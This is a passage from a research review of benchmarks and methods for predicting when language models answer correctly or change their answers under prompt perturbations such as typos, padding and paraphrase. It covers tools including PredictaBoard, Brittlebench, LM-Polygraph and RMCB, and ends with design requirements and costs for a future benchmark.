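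PredictaBoard has results for 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, and for 38 of them on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 simple predictors for each model on the text of the MMLU-Pro questions. Most had an AUROC close to 0.5, and the best were near 0.7. When up to 20% of the answers to the kept questions could be wrong, the best model-predictor pairs kept a good share of questions, but the share fell sharply at tolerances of 10% and 5%. The most accurate model got 75% of the questions right, so a perfect predictor would have kept 94% of them at a tolerance of 20% and 79% at 5%.

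When Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the same predictors to BIG-Bench Hard, the PVR values were lower and different pairs scored highest. Part of the drop may be due to the different set of models, because the three versions of GPT-4o, including the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro, have no BIG-Bench Hard results. But the predictors also performed worse, especially in calibration.

The planned competition would exclude nearly all stability-based predictors because its rules forbid using the language model's outputs, although a predictor may use the model's internal activations on the question. The software can score other kinds of predictor outside the competition.

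*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger question-only baseline. The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning each question requires, and trained predictors on the ratings. These outperformed predictors based on text embeddings or fine-tuning, especially on new tasks. But two paraphrases of a question make nearly the same demands, so these predictors would give them nearly the same score. They could predict correctness but would help little in predicting flips.

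### Brittlebench: measuring sensitivity

Stability-based predictors need perturbed prompts, which PredictaBoard lacks. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides code that applies many kinds of perturbation to existing benchmarks. It measures how sensitive language models are to these perturbations but does not test predictors. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most harmful perturbation of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

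| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline loss of about 21% matches the effect of padding on the smallest Llama model. Paraphrasing, the perturbation that many predictors use, reduced average accuracy the least in six of the eight models studied, all except GPT-5 and Qwen3 4B. Romanou and colleagues note that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier by standardizing their wording. A benchmark that used only paraphrases would therefore miss much of the instability that typos and formatting cause.

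A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. To estimate how much of the variation in results comes from the prompt, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of correctness into two parts. If a model answers question $i$ correctly under a share $p_i$ of the perturbations, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

The first part reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and the second reflects changes within a question. The second made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because each prompt was run only once, so sampling noise counts as an effect of the prompt.

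The share also depends on accuracy, so it is hard to compare between models. Suppose a model's values of $p_i$ on four questions are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The prompt's share of the variance is then 27%. If the model learns to answer the last question correctly under every wording, the share rises to 57%, although one question is unstable in both cases. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high shares on MMLU and GPQA to a similar saturation effect.

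### Standard perturbations and graded severity

Two papers that test "typos" may make quite different edits. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) addresses this with a public catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families, from misspellings and changes of date format to round-trip translation. Each call applies one perturbation, and rule-based perturbations give the same output for the same text and settings. The catalogue comes from IBM Research and contains no benchmark of model answers.

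Tran used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether perturbations preserved meaning, but only on six input texts. Formatting and padding changes always passed, and word-level changes passed 74% of the time. Perturbations meant to preserve meaning passed 67% of the time on average. The judge also makes mistakes, such as accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". Anyone building a benchmark would need to check the perturbations again on the benchmark's questions.

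*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) adds graded severity. It expands 100 school arithmetic problems into 4,473 tests in seven families, each with up to five severity levels. It defines "stability" as accuracy weighted by the size of the text change, so a model that repeats one wrong answer every time scores zero, even though that answer is perfectly stable by the definition used here.

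One of the seven families makes the problem unanswerable, for example by removing a necessary number. A good model should then stop giving its original answer. Tests like these would be a useful control for stability-based predictors, which might otherwise treat every changed answer as a bad sign.

### LM-Polygraph: a common pipeline

*LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced a software library that runs many uncertainty methods through one interface. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) extended it into a benchmark with eleven tasks, including question answering, translation, summarization and fact-checking. The benchmark can also calibrate any method's scores using the same labelled answers, which removes the unfair advantage that trained predictors had in several earlier comparisons. But none of the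 methods it lists rewords the prompt.

The results show why simple baselines matter. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one) by answer length in characters, averaged over Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B.

| Method | 1–2 | 25–85 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
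| Agreement in meaning between samples (DegMat) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

The answer's probability, which takes no extra model calls, was among the best scores for the shortest answers. Vashurin and colleagues criticize many studies for omitting it, and the CCPS comparison omits it too. For long answers, agreement between samples worked much better than probability. The longer answers also come mostly from different tasks, so length alone may not explain the difference. Even so, a predictor that beats token probability on single-letter answers may not beat repeated sampling on paragraph-length ones.

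### What each resource supplies

The last row lists RMCB, the benchmark for reasoning models mentioned in the first section (*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*).

| Resource | Perturbed responses | Stability labels | Hidden test data | Matched budgets | Unseen perturbation types | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSET | yes | no, but can be computed | no | no | no, rewording only | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-NeMo |
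| PredictaBoard | no | no | no | partly, no outputs allowed | no | 41, up to GPT-4o |
| Brittlebench | code to produce them | no, correctness only | no | no predictors | many types, none held back | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, six open models |
| Golsefid's tests | yes | no, correctness only | no | no predictors | seven families, none held back | o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two others |
| perturber | no | no | no | no predictors | 68 types, all public | none |
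| LM-Polygraph | no | no | no | partly, same data and labels | no | Mistral 7B, Stable LM 2 12B, GPT-4o-mini |
| RMCB | no | no | no | partly, same labels and size limit | no | six open reasoning models |

None of them tests whether a predictor trained on some perturbations can forecast flips under others.

### Older models and short answers

The predictors themselves have mostly been tried on small or old models:

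| Predictor | Language models tested |
|---|---|
| SPUQ | several, including GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| Pedapati and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, Flan-UL2, Mistral 7B, GPT-4 |
| Sam and colleagues | Llama 3 in three sizes, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini |
| CCPS | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Mistral Small 24B |
| CaliDist | Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| ASMI | Qwen3 4B and 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B |
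| Tong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B |

The table includes no 2026 frontier models. Zeng and colleagues tested such models on predicting flips, but they prompted the models for predictions instead of training a classifier on perturbed responses.

Reasoning models are a harder test for confidence estimators. RMCB contains 347,496 pieces of written reasoning, and its test questions come from different datasets than its training questions. The best of more than ten estimators, a text classifier that read the whole reasoning, had an average AUROC of only 0.672, compared with 0.603 for the models' stated confidence.

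RMCB tested no perturbation methods, although several of the researchers who built it also developed CCPS. They left out methods based on repeated answers because these take too much computation, and they consider CCPS impractical for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. The size of the data does not rule CCPS out, however. With a vocabulary of 128,000, storing the original and five perturbed sets of probabilities for 4,096 tokens would take about three billion numbers, but a program could compute the 75 features for each token and then discard its probabilities. Wen and colleagues have applied embedding perturbations to written reasoning, though only to rank the steps within one response.

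What to perturb is less obvious for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists tool failures and changed data formats alongside paraphrases as tests of robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates an agent's consistency under identical conditions from its robustness when conditions change. This is the same distinction as the one between sampling noise and the effect of a perturbation.

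Existing studies of agents' confidence mostly observe a run without perturbing it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), for example, combines confidence signals from the whole run. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. Any perturbation method for agents should therefore have to beat the step-number baseline too.

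Benchmark labels can also limit what a study tests. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) uses τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and can score only whole runs because the benchmark does not label individual turns. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) excludes the benchmark's telecom tasks because current agents nearly always succeed at them, so there are few failures to predict.

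### What a benchmark would have to contain

A benchmark for these predictors would need to store the full text of every response so that researchers could compute both correctness and stability. The stability label should come from perturbations the predictor has not seen. If a question has ten rewordings and the predictor receives the answers to five, it would forecast how many of the other five produce the same answer. Its forecast would have to be more accurate than one that assumes the same share of matches as in the five it received.

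The test should also include whole families of perturbation that were held out of training. For example, researchers might train a predictor on paraphrases and padding, then test it on typos and misleading hints. Tests in which the answer ought to change would show whether the predictor counts justified changes as instability.

A benchmark needs several responses to each prompt to separate flips from sampling noise. In the earlier example, a model that answers A 80% of the time and B otherwise gives different answers to two identical prompts 32% of the time. Basing the label on the most common answer in each of two sets of five responses lowers this false-flip rate to 11%.

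The comparison should follow the rules given earlier for a fair test, with results at several fixed numbers of model calls, such as 5, 10 and 25. The baselines should include a constant score, the answer's probability, repeated sampling and a predictor that reads only the question.

The questions must also be hard enough that current models get some of them wrong. If a model makes 30 errors on 1,000 questions, an AUROC of 0.80 typically has a margin of error of about ±0.08, which is larger than many published gains. With 300 errors, the margin is about ±0.03.

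### Costs, withdrawn models and leaked questions

With 3,000 questions, 20 perturbed versions of each and five responses per version, one language model would produce 315,000 responses, counting those to the original prompts. At 4,000 tokens of reasoning per response, that is 1.26 billion tokens. Brittlebench took more than 1,800 runs over whole benchmarks, even though it runs each prompt once and most of its tasks need only short answers. To reduce the computation, a benchmark could use all 3,000 questions for a few models and a random sample of them for the rest.

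If responses were stored, many studies could share the cost of collecting them, because any method that used the stored perturbations could be tested without new calls. The responses would also remain usable after a company withdrew the model from its API, although nobody could then try new perturbations on it. Methods that write their own perturbations or read hidden states would therefore need a second track with open models, whose weights researchers can keep. Razavi and colleagues chose open models for this reason.

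Questions that leaked into a model's training data would distort measurements of stability as well as accuracy. A model that has memorized a question's published wording may answer that version correctly and fail on a paraphrase, so the benchmark would partly measure memorization. PromptSET is at risk because its questions come from the public training sets of TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

Keeping the test questions secret is only a partial solution, because testing a black-box method on a commercial model requires sending every question and its perturbed versions to the company that runs the model. The organizers could write new questions for each round and publish the old ones afterwards. They would also need to number the benchmark's versions, since results change as it is revised. Tran cites a maximum accuracy loss of 12% from an earlier version of Brittlebench, while the October 2026 version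 gives about 21%.
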